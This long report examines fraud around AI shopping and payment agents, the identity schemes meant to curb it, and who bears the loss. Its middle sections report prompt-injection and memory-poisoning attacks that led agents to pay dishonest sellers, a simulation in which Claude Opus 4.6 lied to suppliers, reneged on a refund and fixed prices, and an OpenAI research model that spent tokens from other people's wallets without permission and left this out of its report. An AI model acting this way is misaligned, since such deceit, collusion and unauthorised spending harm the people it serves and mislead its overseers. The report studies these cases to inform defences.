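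Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, released in November 2025, is a simulated market in which customer agents order from business agents. Some of the businesses lied about their credentials or invented reviews, and others put hidden instructions in their messages. These instructions led agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and on some small open models to send all their payments to the dishonest business, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. The customer agents also tended to take the first offer over better ones that came later, so a fraudster who answers fastest would benefit even without hidden instructions.

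Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports a November 2026 test in which nine models did Christmas shopping in 6,156 runs and bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of them. Only Claude Opus, Anthropic's model, never did. If each model had the same number of runs, the other eight bought the fake deal about 42% of the time on average. Claude Opus might also have bought a less obvious fake.

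Prompt injection also persists. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, and concludes that all four exploited the same flaw. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Another poisoned an agent's memory, the notes it keeps between tasks, so the agent could keep misbehaving after the hostile text was gone.

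A fraudster may not even need a convincing shop, because a short comment planted on a forum may be enough. Tom's Guide's *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams* describes an experiment on AI research agents, which read many web pages and write up what they find. The researchers ran the full attack on three open-source agents in a closed copy of the web. They could not attack commercial agents without posting the text publicly, so they counted how often those agents cite users' posts. Google's Gemini Deep Research drew about 12% of its citations from such posts, and OpenAI's equivalent drew a much smaller share. The same planted comment would therefore reach users of Google's agent far more often than users of OpenAI's.

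Tests such as Podqi's and Manic's are good for comparing models and finding weak points, but they don't measure how often agents meet fake shops during ordinary shopping, and a fraud rate would also depend on that. Multiplying Podqi's 9% by Manic's 37% therefore doesn't show that about 3% of agent purchases will go to fake shops. Podqi chose questions about particular brands, a risky site is often not an obvious fake, and Manic's agents met a fake deal because somebody had put one in front of them. In ChatGPT Wallet, a person also checks the basket, and the bank can refuse the payment.

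### When the agent does the cheating

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages a vending-machine business for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices and answers emails. It is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund but then decided not to pay it, and it lied to suppliers to get better prices. In a version with several competing machines, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices.

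The customers were simulated, and a model that suspects this may behave worse than it would with real ones. The instructions were unusually ruthless, though real owners write similar ones. For example, Pash told Lobstar Wilde to multiply its money by twenty and doesn't seem to have cared much how. A Claude Opus model cheated in this simulation, yet Claude Opus was the only model that never fell for Manic's fake deal. The two tests may have used different versions, and an agent that is hard to deceive isn't necessarily honest.

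An agent can also take money when nobody has told it to make any. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that on June 26, 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a crypto trading app and run it on a test version of Ethereum. Running the code there required a small fee in test tokens, which have little real value. The prompt gave the model no funded wallet and no permission to spend tokens.

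After failing to get free tokens, the model wrote a program that checked 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases (sets of words that work as passwords) were public. It found one with enough tokens and spent them. In its logs, it considered whether it had permission and decided the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens were worthless. It then left the spending out of its final report.

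Marino and Juels had predicted this kind of behaviour, arguing that agents will seek cryptocurrency because it makes so many other goals easier to reach. OpenAI's model had to pay a fee to finish its task. The sum was trivial, but such cases are hard to count when they are discovered late. OpenAI found the spending on September 25, 91 days after it happened, while auditing earlier runs, and a shopper with no logs to audit might never notice.

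An agent can also serve someone other than its user. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) describes a study by Princeton and the University of Washington in which 23 models booked flights while the platform's incentives conflicted with the user's interests. Fifteen favoured a more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Fraud statistics would not include this, because the customer gets a real flight and may never learn that a cheaper one was available.

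Collusion would be just as hard to detect. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put pricing agents built on language models in simulated markets. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical reverse case, in which buyers' agents agree on the most they will pay suppliers. Either arrangement could break competition law, but neither would show up as payment fraud, because every payment goes where the payer intended.

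### How much agent fraud is on record

The large official numbers are for fraud in which criminals use AI to deceive people. Report Fraud, the UK's national reporting agency, recorded a 370% increase in 2025–26 in reports that identified AI as an enabler of the fraud, according to RUSI, but the percentage alone doesn't show how many reports there were. The FBI linked $893 million to AI in 2025, but that total doesn't show how much of the money an agent paid out.

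*Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes criminals who offered people an "AI trading agent" that installed malware. The malware replaced the crypto wallets in a victim's browser with copies that sent the passwords to the attackers. A search of fraud reports for "AI agent" would find this case, although the agent was only bait and the victims were people.

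The payment industry has more data on fake shops than on agents. The *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* from Recorded Future, which sells such intelligence, identified more than 3,600 scam merchant accounts in 2025, linked to over 40 countries. It gives the increase over 2024 as 2.5 times in one place and reports that detections more than quadrupled in another. Scam merchant accounts let fake shops take card payments, so fraudsters who want to sell to shopping agents already have a way to get paid without persuading anyone to use cryptocurrency.

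In its discussion of AI agents, Recorded Future predicts higher fraud losses until better safeguards mature, but gives no count or estimate. It also says criminals' experiments with agents moved from theory to practice in 2025, citing a guide that one criminal published in April and a spying campaign, run largely by an AI system, that Anthropic disclosed in November. An attempt to buy the same AI service fraudulently coincided with that campaign. None of these cases involved deceiving a shopping agent or stealing through one.

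The Grok theft is therefore the only one of these cases in which a fraudster took a known sum by deceiving an agent. One case is too few to estimate a fraud rate, and the true number is surely higher. Visa could produce a better count because its network creates separate tokens for the Visa cards in ChatGPT Wallet, which would let it track disputes on those payments. Payments by an agent that signs in with a customer's bank password are harder to distinguish from the customer's own.

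### Scoring two of the predictions

The forecast gave a 60% chance that, by the end of 2027, at least half the money stolen through agents would go to someone posing as a known firm, person or agent. The copycat shops fit the pattern, but strictly they don't count because people, not agents, paid them. The Grok theft is hard to classify because the thief didn't pose as anyone, but got Grok to repeat the order so that it reached Bankr's bot under a name the bot trusted. The share so far is either 100% or zero, depending on whether that counts as impersonation.

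A fairer rule would count a theft only if the fraudster used somebody else's name or appearance, which would exclude the Grok case. Hidden instructions would then be evidence against the prediction, because they work without a disguise. Fake shops would be evidence for it, especially while most agent purchases go through ordinary shop websites. There is no good reason yet to change the 60% forecast. The bigger risk is that nobody will publish enough loss figures to score the question, since even the official notice about the copycat shops gave none.

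The other prediction was a 70% chance that, by the end of 2028, the fraud rate by value would be at least three times as high on stablecoins as on cards. The Grok case shows why this might happen. The blockchain transfer could not be reversed, and most of the money came back only because whoever held it returned it. But the evidence is biased, because anyone can see a large blockchain theft, while a card theft of the same size stays in a bank's private records. Neither of the emptied wallets lost stablecoins, so neither loss counts toward the prediction.

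Agents' stablecoin payments total so little that a small amount of theft would reach the threshold. Cards lose about 6.4 cents per $100 to fraud worldwide, and the prediction requires about three times that rate on stablecoins, or about 19 cents per $100. At its August 2026 pace, x402 would move about $7.8 million in a year, so thefts of about $15,000 would be enough. That is less than a tenth of what the attacker took from Grok's wallet. Excluding fake payments from the total would further reduce the amount needed.

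A thief also takes the wallet's balance, and an agent that pays five cents at a time may hold hundreds of dollars. Theft can therefore be large relative to payments even if few people lose money, which justifies raising the probability from 70% to 75%. This also makes the measure fragile, because one theft could settle the question and a year without one would put the stablecoin rate at zero.

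## Controls on agent identity

A thief emptied Grok's wallet without using a false identity. Bankr's bot correctly identified the message as coming from Grok's account, but wrongly treated it as the wallet owner's approval of the transfer. To prevent this kind of theft, an identity check for agents has to establish that the owner approved the transfer, as well as which account sent the message.

### Software, operator and principal

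In the running-shoe purchase, the software is a dot, the operator (whoever runs the software and is responsible for it) is OpenAI, and the principal is the woman in Ohio. A shop may need to confirm each of these separately. A criminal's program can claim to be a dot. A genuine dot can act for someone who has broken into another customer's account. A genuine dot acting for the right customer can still buy something she never authorised.

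Banks often can't confirm an agent's identity. When an agent signs in with a customer's password, the bank sees little besides a correct password. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Pape (2026) reports that two industry leaders think banks designed their fraud and identity controls without software customers in mind.

Identity checks cannot establish honesty. A shop trading under its real name can still keep the money and send nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers in a simulation where its identity was not in doubt.

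### Signed requests in Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

A website usually recognises a program by the name it gives and the internet address it connects from. Lohe and Allen point out in *Securing agentic commerce* that a fraudulent program can fake both. Their employer, Cloudflare, worked with Visa on a replacement, the Trusted Agent Protocol, which Visa launched in October 2025 (Visa, 2025).

The protocol uses digital signatures. An agent's developer keeps a private key secret and makes a matching public key available. Anyone with the public key can check that the private key produced a signature, but can't produce one. A visit to a shop works like this:

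1. The developer registers the agent with Visa, which puts the public key in a directory. According to Digital Transactions, agents join through Visa Intelligent Commerce, the company's programme for shopping agents.
2. When the agent requests a page, it attaches the time, an expiry time, the identifier of its key, a number it will never use again, and a label that marks the visit as browsing or paying. It signs all of these together with the addresses of the site and the page.
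3. Cloudflare, acting for the shop, looks up the key. It checks that the signature hasn't expired, that the number is new and that the label is valid, and then verifies the signature itself.
4. The shop's own rules determine whether the agent may browse or buy.

In Cloudflare's example, the signature is valid for an hour. A thief who copies the signed request can't send it again, because Cloudflare has already seen its one-time number, and can't use it at another shop, because the signature covers the site's address.

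The protocol works through ordinary web requests, so it could cover agents that fill in a shop's own pages. These agents now place most agent orders.

Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the guide that accompanies the sample code, describes a valid signature as evidence that the agent has the user's permission. This overstates what the signature shows. The key belongs to the developer and the customer signs nothing, so the signature alone establishes only that an approved developer is vouching for a customer through its software.

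### Credentials tied to a person

A delegation credential, which the principal signs, shows what an agent is authorized to do. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) gives the example of a user who signs a statement that an agent may spend up to 5 ether a day on cloud services. A seller can check the user's signature and whether the user has since withdrawn permission.

Acharya argues that a thief who steals the agent's key gains nothing without the user's credential. This seems too strong, because an agent has to present the credential to use it. A thief who takes over the agent will probably get both and can spend up to the limit until the user notices. The credential still caps the loss, which is a big improvement over a bank password with no cap.

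Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, also tie the agent to a verified person and to its exact code. Their prototype works in five steps:

1. An approved institution checks that the user is a real person. The user then registers on a blockchain with a proof that this check took place, which doesn't reveal their name.
2. The user's device scans their face and stores a numerical description of it in the agent's settings.
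3. The user registers the agent. Its identifier combines a digital fingerprint of its code, another of its settings, and the user's own identifier, so anyone who alters the code ends up with a different identifier.
4. For each task, the user passes a face check and signs a credential that states the task, what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
5. The agent gives the seller this credential and a mathematical proof that the registered code is running and that the owner passed the face check. The seller also confirms that nobody has revoked the credential.

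The face check compares two lists of 128 numbers, one from the stored face (s) and one from the new picture (c). The similarity score has to reach a threshold τ:

(c · s) / (|c| × |s|) ≥ τ

If each face were represented by two numbers instead of 128, a stored face of (3, 4) and a new picture of (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96. A picture of (5, 0) would score 15/25, or 0.6. A threshold of 0.9 would accept the first picture and reject the second. The agent can prove that the score passed the threshold without revealing either list of numbers.

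Frequent face checks would take away much of an agent's independence. Lin and colleagues want a check before each sensitive operation, and ChatGPT Wallet already does something similar with a fingerprint. Less frequent checks give weaker evidence that the owner wanted a particular purchase.

The code check also verifies less than it seems to. Most agents send their questions to a language model on a company's servers. Binding Agent ID can prove that an answer came from OpenAI, for example, but not that the answer was sensible. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in an invoice would still pass every check, because its code stays the same. Lin and colleagues present their operator check as a defence against "command injection attacks", but it only stops people other than the owner from operating the agent directly.

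### Know your agent

Banks must identify their customers and watch for suspicious payments, under rules known as "know your customer". In *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*, Ayers, who runs Socure, a company that sells identity checks, proposes an equivalent for agents. It would establish what the agent is and who is behind it, confirm what it may do and for whom, keep someone accountable for each action, and keep monitoring the agent's behaviour.

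A payment company that followed this plan might first ask an agent's developer for company records. It would then link each copy of the agent to a customer whose identity it had already checked, and record that customer's spending limits. Finally, it would monitor payments and suspend any agent that behaved unusually, such as one that normally bought groceries but began sending money to new accounts at night.

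Monitoring is the most promising part, because it continues after approval, as PayPal's did, though it will need warning signs that suit software customers.

Ayers concedes that the whole framework fails if the underlying customer checks are poor. Visa's signatures are likewise only as reliable as the approval that put the key in the directory.

### What the checks do about each fraud

| Fraud | Signed requests | Credential tied to a person | Know-your-agent checks |
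|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the agent's card, password or key | Stop unregistered bots from posing as approved agents; otherwise leave it alone | Stops a thief who can't pass the face check; otherwise caps the loss | Make it traceable; monitoring may cut it short |
| Deceiving the agent | Leave it alone | Makes it traceable; caps the loss | Make it traceable; monitoring may cut it short |
| Fake offers | Leave them alone | Stops sellers from posing as a registered seller | Make them traceable if the company also checks sellers |
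| Fake activity | Leave it alone | Makes it traceable if everyone has to register | Make it traceable |
| Cheating by the agent | Make it traceable to the developer | Makes it traceable to the owner | Make it traceable; monitoring may cut it short |

Visa's protocol identifies the buyer to the shop but not the shop to the buyer. An agent that visited one of the copycat Russell & Bromley sites could present a valid signature. The fraudsters might even gain from the protocol, because it also lets agents pass on a customer's email address, phone number and loyalty numbers.

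In Binding Agent ID, the buyer's agent and the seller's agent check each other's identity. This would expose a copy posing as a registered shop, but not a new seller who registered honestly and never shipped anything.

Binding Agent ID could help most against fake activity because it publishes a list of each user's agents. A ranking could then count fifty agents with one owner as a single customer. Analysts of x402 had to guess from funding patterns which wallets belonged together. The approach depends on compulsory registration and on checks that stop one person from registering as many people. ERC-8004 has neither, and most of its reviewers look like Sybil accounts.

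Evidence from real shops is missing. Visa promotes its protocol as a way to reduce fraud but publishes no fraud rates for shops before and after they adopt it. In *From bot to buyer*, Forestell (2025), Visa's product chief, reports that malicious bot transactions rose by 25% in six months and by 40% in the United States, but gives neither the number of such transactions nor the growth in honest ones, so the rise can't be turned into a fraud rate.

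### Padlocks and recruited account holders

The web has already tried a large identity scheme of this kind. To offer an encrypted connection, a website's operator applies for a certificate, and for the ordinary type the issuer checks only that the applicant controls the site's name. Browsers long showed a padlock next to the address of any site with a certificate. Phishers can get valid certificates because they control the names they register. For example, someone who registers Russell & Bromley's web address with "london" added can get one as easily as the real shop.

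In *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (World Economic Forum, 2026), Andrew Shikiar credits the browser padlock with giving people a reason to trust a stranger's website with their card number. Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards. The encryption that the padlock indicated stopped outsiders from reading card numbers on their way to the shop. But a fraudulent copy of a shop's website could show the same padlock, so shoppers who took it as a sign of honesty were easier to cheat.

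Agent schemes that let anyone register will have the same weakness. Visa does more than a certificate issuer because it approves agents before listing them. That approval is closer to the checks banks run when someone opens an account, which criminals have also found ways around.

Money mules used their own accounts and genuine documents, so a bank that checked their identity would have found nothing wrong. Other criminals invent customers by mixing real and false details.

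Shops also go through checks before they can take card payments. Recorded Future found 3,600 scam merchant accounts, or about one for every 49,000 of the more than 175 million places that Forestell says accept Visa. The comparison is rough, because a merchant account is not the same as a location and Recorded Future may have missed other scam accounts. The checks may well keep most criminals out, but a fake shop needs only one approved account to take card payments.

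A criminal could recruit people to register agents, as others recruit mules. If a recruit is paid $300, the mule's cut in the earlier example, and each fraudulent order brings in $100, the criminal breaks even after three orders, which software can place in under a minute. Investigators could trace the agent only to the recruit, who may not have known what the job was for. Repeated face checks would help, since the recruit would have to stay available to pass them.

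### Standards in late 2026

Most of the standards are unfinished. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on how agents sign in, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. A second group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for agent payments, starting from Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which both record what a user has authorised.

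FIDO wants to let users instruct agents without handing over passwords, let services verify that an agent acts for a signed-in user, and keep agents' purchases within limits that the user sets. In September, Shikiar still described this as future work. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* likewise describes specifications in development. Billions of accounts now use passkeys, FIDO's replacement for passwords, and that experience is a good reason to expect a usable result, but not by any particular date.

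Shikiar also argues that standards need certification, meaning tests of whether a product follows the specification. A certified agent could still be dishonest, just as a site with a padlock could be. Prove, an identity company that takes part in the FIDO work, supports the effort but sees gaps in the plans and advocates a somewhat different framework. In FIDO's own announcement, a Prove executive objects to relying on a single check when a user delegates a task. Prove has a commercial interest because it sells identity checks, but the recruited-holder problem supports the objection.

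Biometric Update lists an expert from NIST, the American government's standards agency, among the speakers on agents at FIDO's Authenticate 2026 conference. The speakers' key tools included biometric binding, which ties a permission to someone's face or fingerprint, and liveness checks, which confirm that a camera sees a living person instead of a picture.

*EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip-card specifications, wants to give shops, banks and networks a way to see what a consumer authorised an agent to do. Card payments don't routinely carry that information today. EMVCo has released a draft for comment. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) describes a related effort to make the companies' separate protocols work together.

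Companies are already releasing products for AI agents, so they may settle many questions before the standards bodies do. Visa, for example, released a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for agents, in November, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).

### Objections and replies

Agent identities could make shopping easier to track, because an agent that presents the same customer identifier everywhere lets shops combine their records. Visa says agents pass on personal details only with the customer's consent. Acharya and Lin and colleagues describe how an agent can prove that its credential allows at least $500 of spending without revealing the actual limit. This protects the details of a single purchase, but it does less for someone whose whole list of agents is on a public blockchain, even under a pseudonym, because one identified purchase could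 expose the rest.

Small developers have a different complaint, which is that shops could block their agents. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes a system for recognising "Visa-approved" agents, and Cloudflare plans a ready-made rule that lets agents registered with Visa or Mastercard past a shop's other bot defences. A shop could then block all other agents, including a student's honest price-comparison agent. Forestell replies that the protocol is open and uses existing web infrastructure, and Visa has published sample code, but only Visa can approve an agent. Shops could reasonably compromise by letting unregistered agents browse and requiring registration only to pay, which is easy because the protocol labels browsing and paying separately.

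The hardest objection to answer is that the card networks control the directories. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains that shops check agents' signatures against Visa's directory, and Mastercard runs a separate one. Networks could favour agents that steer customers toward their cards. Visa points to its work with independent standards bodies, though members from Visa and Mastercard chair FIDO's payments group.

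Card networks can put pressure on a careless company, as they did on PayPal, but a registry that nobody controls could not. The networks' power over payments may therefore be worth keeping, provided that a rejected developer can appeal to someone outside the network.

### Judging a proposed scheme

A buyer, shop or regulator can learn most of what matters about an identity scheme from three questions:

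1. Who issues the identity, and do they lose anything if they approve a criminal? Lenders in the American pandemic loan programme did not, and many of them approved suspicious loans.
2. Who can revoke the identity, and how fast? Visa can withdraw a key from its directory, but Cloudflare keeps copies of keys it has already looked up, and Lohe and Allen don't specify how often it refreshes them. In Binding Agent ID, the owner can deregister an agent. That helps after a theft, but a dishonest owner has no reason to do it.
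3. Who pays when the identity is false? Visa's launch statement promises nothing to a shop that admits a wrongly approved agent. Binding Agent ID may help a victim find the person responsible, but it holds no money to repay anyone.

If the last question has no answer for a scheme, forecasters should treat the scheme as a way to trace fraud and should not lower their predicted fraud rate until loss figures improve.

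## Rules on who bears the loss

When a fraudster takes money through an AI agent and disappears, the loss could fall on the agent's owner, the bank, the company that built the agent, or the payment firm at the other end. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) cites the law firm Gamma Law, which points out that a court can't order the agent itself to pay damages, because software has no legal personality in the United States. Which of the other parties has to pay affects how much fraud happens, because whoever expects to pay has a reason to prevent it.

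### The cheapest precaution

Economists usually recommend putting a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi applied this idea to road accidents in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Wagman (2026) suggests the same test for AI agents in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 small firms use the same agent to pay invoices, and that invoices with hidden instructions cost each firm an average of £50 a year, or £50,000 in total. The developer, the bank and the firms' owners could each do something to reduce these losses.

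| Who acts | Precaution | Cost per year | Loss prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Filter hidden text | £10,000 | £40,000 | £30,000 |
| Bank | Phone customers about new payees | £20,000 | £30,000 | £10,000 |
| Owners | Check every invoice by hand | £40,000 | £45,000 | £5,000 |

The owners would prevent the most fraud, but the developer's filter would save the most money overall. The filter would leave only £10,000 of losses, so the bank's £20,000 of phone calls would cost more than they could save.

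But if the developer pays for everything, owners have no reason to take even easy precautions, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose setting a spending limit costs an owner £1 of time and halves the remaining loss per firm, from £10 to £5. An owner who bears a share *s* of the loss saves £5 × *s* by setting the limit, so it is worthwhile only if *s* is more than 20%. A rule that leaves a quarter of the loss with the owner therefore leads to both the filter and the limit, while a rule that leaves the owner none of it leads only to the filter.

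Nobody has published the real costs for agents, so we can't use the principle to calculate who should bear the loss. Two earlier payment disputes give some idea of what happens when different people bear the loss.

### Cash machines in two countries

In 1980 Dorothy Judd, a New York bank customer, disputed cash withdrawals that Citibank had recorded on her account. Citibank relied on its computer records, but the judge refused to treat them as infallible because no customer could disprove them. Federal rules from about the same time also require the bank to show that a disputed withdrawal was authorised.

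British banks told customers that their cash machines could not be wrong, so anyone who complained had to be mistaken or lying. In 1994 a court convicted John Munden, a police officer, of attempted fraud after he complained to his building society about withdrawals he said he had not made. He won his appeal two years later.

Ross Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) collects cases of cash machine fraud. Very few of the thieves had broken the codes that protected PINs. Some were bank staff, some stole cards and PINs from the post, and some exploited badly written software. Banks could have prevented most of this fraud, while customers could have prevented very little.

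Anderson and Tyler Moore reported in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that British banks spent more on security than American ones but still suffered more fraud. They thought British bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and had grown careless as a result.

That comparison covers only two countries, which differed in more than their liability rules, and Anderson was an expert witness for Munden's defence. But the explanation fits the thefts he described. A company that can blame the customer for anything its system does has little reason to find out what went wrong.

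### Repaying deceived customers in Britain

Britain has since moved a different kind of loss from customers to banks. Since October 7, 2024, when a fraudster tricks a consumer, charity or micro-enterprise (a firm with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover) into making a bank transfer, the victim's bank has had to repay up to £85,000, normally within five business days. The bank can deduct £100 from the repayment. It can refuse to repay a victim who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, but it can't refuse a vulnerable customer for negligence.

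The bank that received the stolen money pays half of the refund. Receiving banks hold the money mules' accounts, and they had much less reason to look for mules when others bore the loss.

The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rules, reported that victims got back 86% of the money lost in eligible cases during the first three months. Critics had feared that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless and encourage false claims. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted 20% fewer cases of authorised push payment (APP) fraud in 2024 than in 2023, but the money lost fell by only 2%. In the first half of 2025, losses were £257.5 million, up 12% on a year earlier, while the number of cases fell again.

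Refunds did not lead to a surge in claims or clearly reduce losses. The early figures can't show much more, because the rules covered less than three months of 2024 and many banks had already been refunding victims under a voluntary code.

### One invoice under five sets of rules

RUSI's example of an invoice with hidden text shows how much the payment method affects who bears the loss. Suppose a British bakery with six staff lets an agent pay its bills, and the agent sends £950 meant for the flour supplier to a fraudster's account, while the supplier still expects to be paid.

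The first possibility is a refund for an **unauthorised payment**. If the owner's general permission to pay invoices doesn't cover this payment, the bank has to refund it by the end of the next business day and can normally charge the bakery at most £35. The bank has to prove that the payment was authorised, and a record that someone used the right password isn't necessarily enough. Its best argument may be that the owner gave the password to software the bank had never vetted. Customers must take reasonable steps to protect their passwords, and a customer who is grossly negligent about this can lose the whole refund.

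**APP reimbursement** would be worth slightly less. The bakery is small enough to qualify, so if deceiving the agent counted as deceiving the owner, it would get back at least £850, with each bank paying £425. British banks commonly warn the payer when the payee's name doesn't match the account. An agent might ignore that warning without the owner seeing it, and it is unclear whether the owner would then count as grossly negligent.

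An American bakery would probably be worse off. **Regulation E**, the federal rule that limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, doesn't protect business accounts. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* defines a consumer as a natural person who uses the service mainly for personal, family or household purposes. State commercial law generally lets a bank leave the loss with the firm if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on.

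If the owner's agent had instead paid a fake plumber's bill from a personal account, Regulation E would apply, but there are at least three ways to read it:

- The agent is only a tool, so the owner made the payment and can't call it unauthorised.
- The agent is like a person who was given the password. Evotek's *AI Shopping Bots* describes an exception to the usual limit on losses when a consumer gives an access device to someone who then exceeds their authority. The owner would again bear the loss.
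- The fraudster made the payment by taking control of the agent, much as malware takes control of a computer. The payment would then be unauthorised, and an owner who reported it within two business days would lose at most $50.

The third reading seems the most sensible for cases of hidden instructions, but it fits less well when the agent simply chose the wrong plumber. Commentators disagree about whether banks or customers are more exposed. *New Reg E Liability* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw, warns banks that they may be taking on liability for agents' mistakes without realizing it. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, argues that under Regulation E, sharing a password transfers liability to the customer.

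With a **card payment**, the bakery could ask its bank for a chargeback because the merchant supplied nothing. If the fraudster has vanished, the payment firm that gave the fraudster a merchant account normally has to cover the refund, so it has a reason to check its merchants. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. Many of the legal rights cover only consumers, so the bakery would depend mostly on the card network's own rules.

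A **stablecoin payment** gives the bakery the least protection. The bakery could only ask the token's issuer to freeze the money before the fraudster moves it, or sue the company that supplied the agent or the wallet. Lawyers still dispute whether Regulation E covers consumers' stablecoin wallets, but it would not cover a business in either case.

### The banks shut agents out

American banks began to act before any court had settled these questions. On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not give outside agents unrestricted access to customers' accounts, according to *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026). RUSI reports that Dimon also urged customers to understand the risks of a "liability transfer".

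*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits until it can establish who is liable for the payments they authorise. Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, although customers can still give some data services read-only access.

Wells Fargo also changed its contract so that, from November 24, if a customer gives an agent their login or permission to make transactions, the bank treats what the agent does as approved by the customer. This applies even if the agent misunderstands its instructions or exceeds its limits, unless consumer law provides otherwise, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired. The bank accepts no duty to check whether the agent had permission. It also reserves the right to block some outside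 AI tools, according to its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*.

Consumers can't waive their rights under Regulation E, because the law behind it voids any agreement to do so. A waiver clause could still matter where the law is unclear, and it may discourage customers from making a claim.

The banks have a reasonable case because they didn't choose these agents, can't inspect them and don't control how they store passwords. Bank of America thinks a person should approve money leaving an account and worries that customers won't be able to trace funds an agent has moved. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, compared technology companies to children with a new toy and argued that AI developers should bear losses directly.

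Fintech companies and consumers can answer that the banks also have money at stake. According to Albu, American lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. An agent that moved $10,000 from an account paying nothing to one paying 4% would earn the customer $400 a year, and the bank would lose a cheap source of funds. Customers also can't easily judge whether a developer has fixed a weakness in its model. And if banks shut agents out completely, some users may move to stablecoin wallets, where they would have even less protection.

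A block can prevent theft, but a liability clause does so only if customers read it and change what they do. Wells Fargo's clause is hardest to justify where it covers the bank's own AI tools. Customers who let someone else use their account are responsible for what that person does through those tools, which the bank can control much more easily than the customer can.

PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on December 7 that regulators were examining banks' liability policies. The next day, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was looking into whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who gave AI agents access. No regulator has announced a finding.

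Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that federal banking agencies left agentic AI out of their guidance during the year, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to address it. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial lawyers expect the issue to end in litigation.

The terms also make fraud harder to measure, as they did with the British figures for online banking fraud. If reported agent fraud falls after the terms change, that might only mean customers are paying for more of it, so a forecaster should also ask banks for the value of refused claims.

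### Two laws that reach less far than they seem to

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the bakery sued its agent's developer in California, the developer couldn't use that defense, but the bakery would still have to prove its case. The developer could still argue that it didn't cause the loss or that the bakery was partly at fault. If the bakery's agent cheated a customer, the bakery couldn't use the autonomy defense either.

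The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, so a person harmed by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. However, it covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, so a purely financial loss doesn't qualify. The directive might help someone whose agent wiped their family photographs, but not someone whose agent sent £950 to a thief. The European Commission also proposed a directive on liability for AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

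AB 316 also raises a question about the forecast that private controls will come before laws, because it is already in force. It covers AI in general and doesn't regulate payments, so it shouldn't count as a law written for agents. The bank blocks are the kind of company action the forecast refers to, but no bank has published its fraud rates from before and after its block, so there is no reason to change the 65% probability.

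### Who should pay

*The Next Wave Arrives* (2025), an interview-based report by the research organisation FinRegLab, lists responsibility for errors and disputes among the most urgent questions about agents in finance. There are five main answers.

| Who pays | What it rewards | How people could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Monitoring payments and finding mule accounts | Customers fake thefts; developers leave the bank to pay for bad software |
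| Developer | Testing agents against tricks; asking before paying someone new | Owners plant hidden text in their own invoices and claim the money back |
| User | Low spending limits; careful choice of agent | Banks and developers skip precautions and blame the customer |
| Shared | Some care by each party | Firms argue over their shares while the victim waits |
| Compulsory insurance | Safer design, if safer agents get lower premiums | Insured developers take more risks; insurers resist valid claims |

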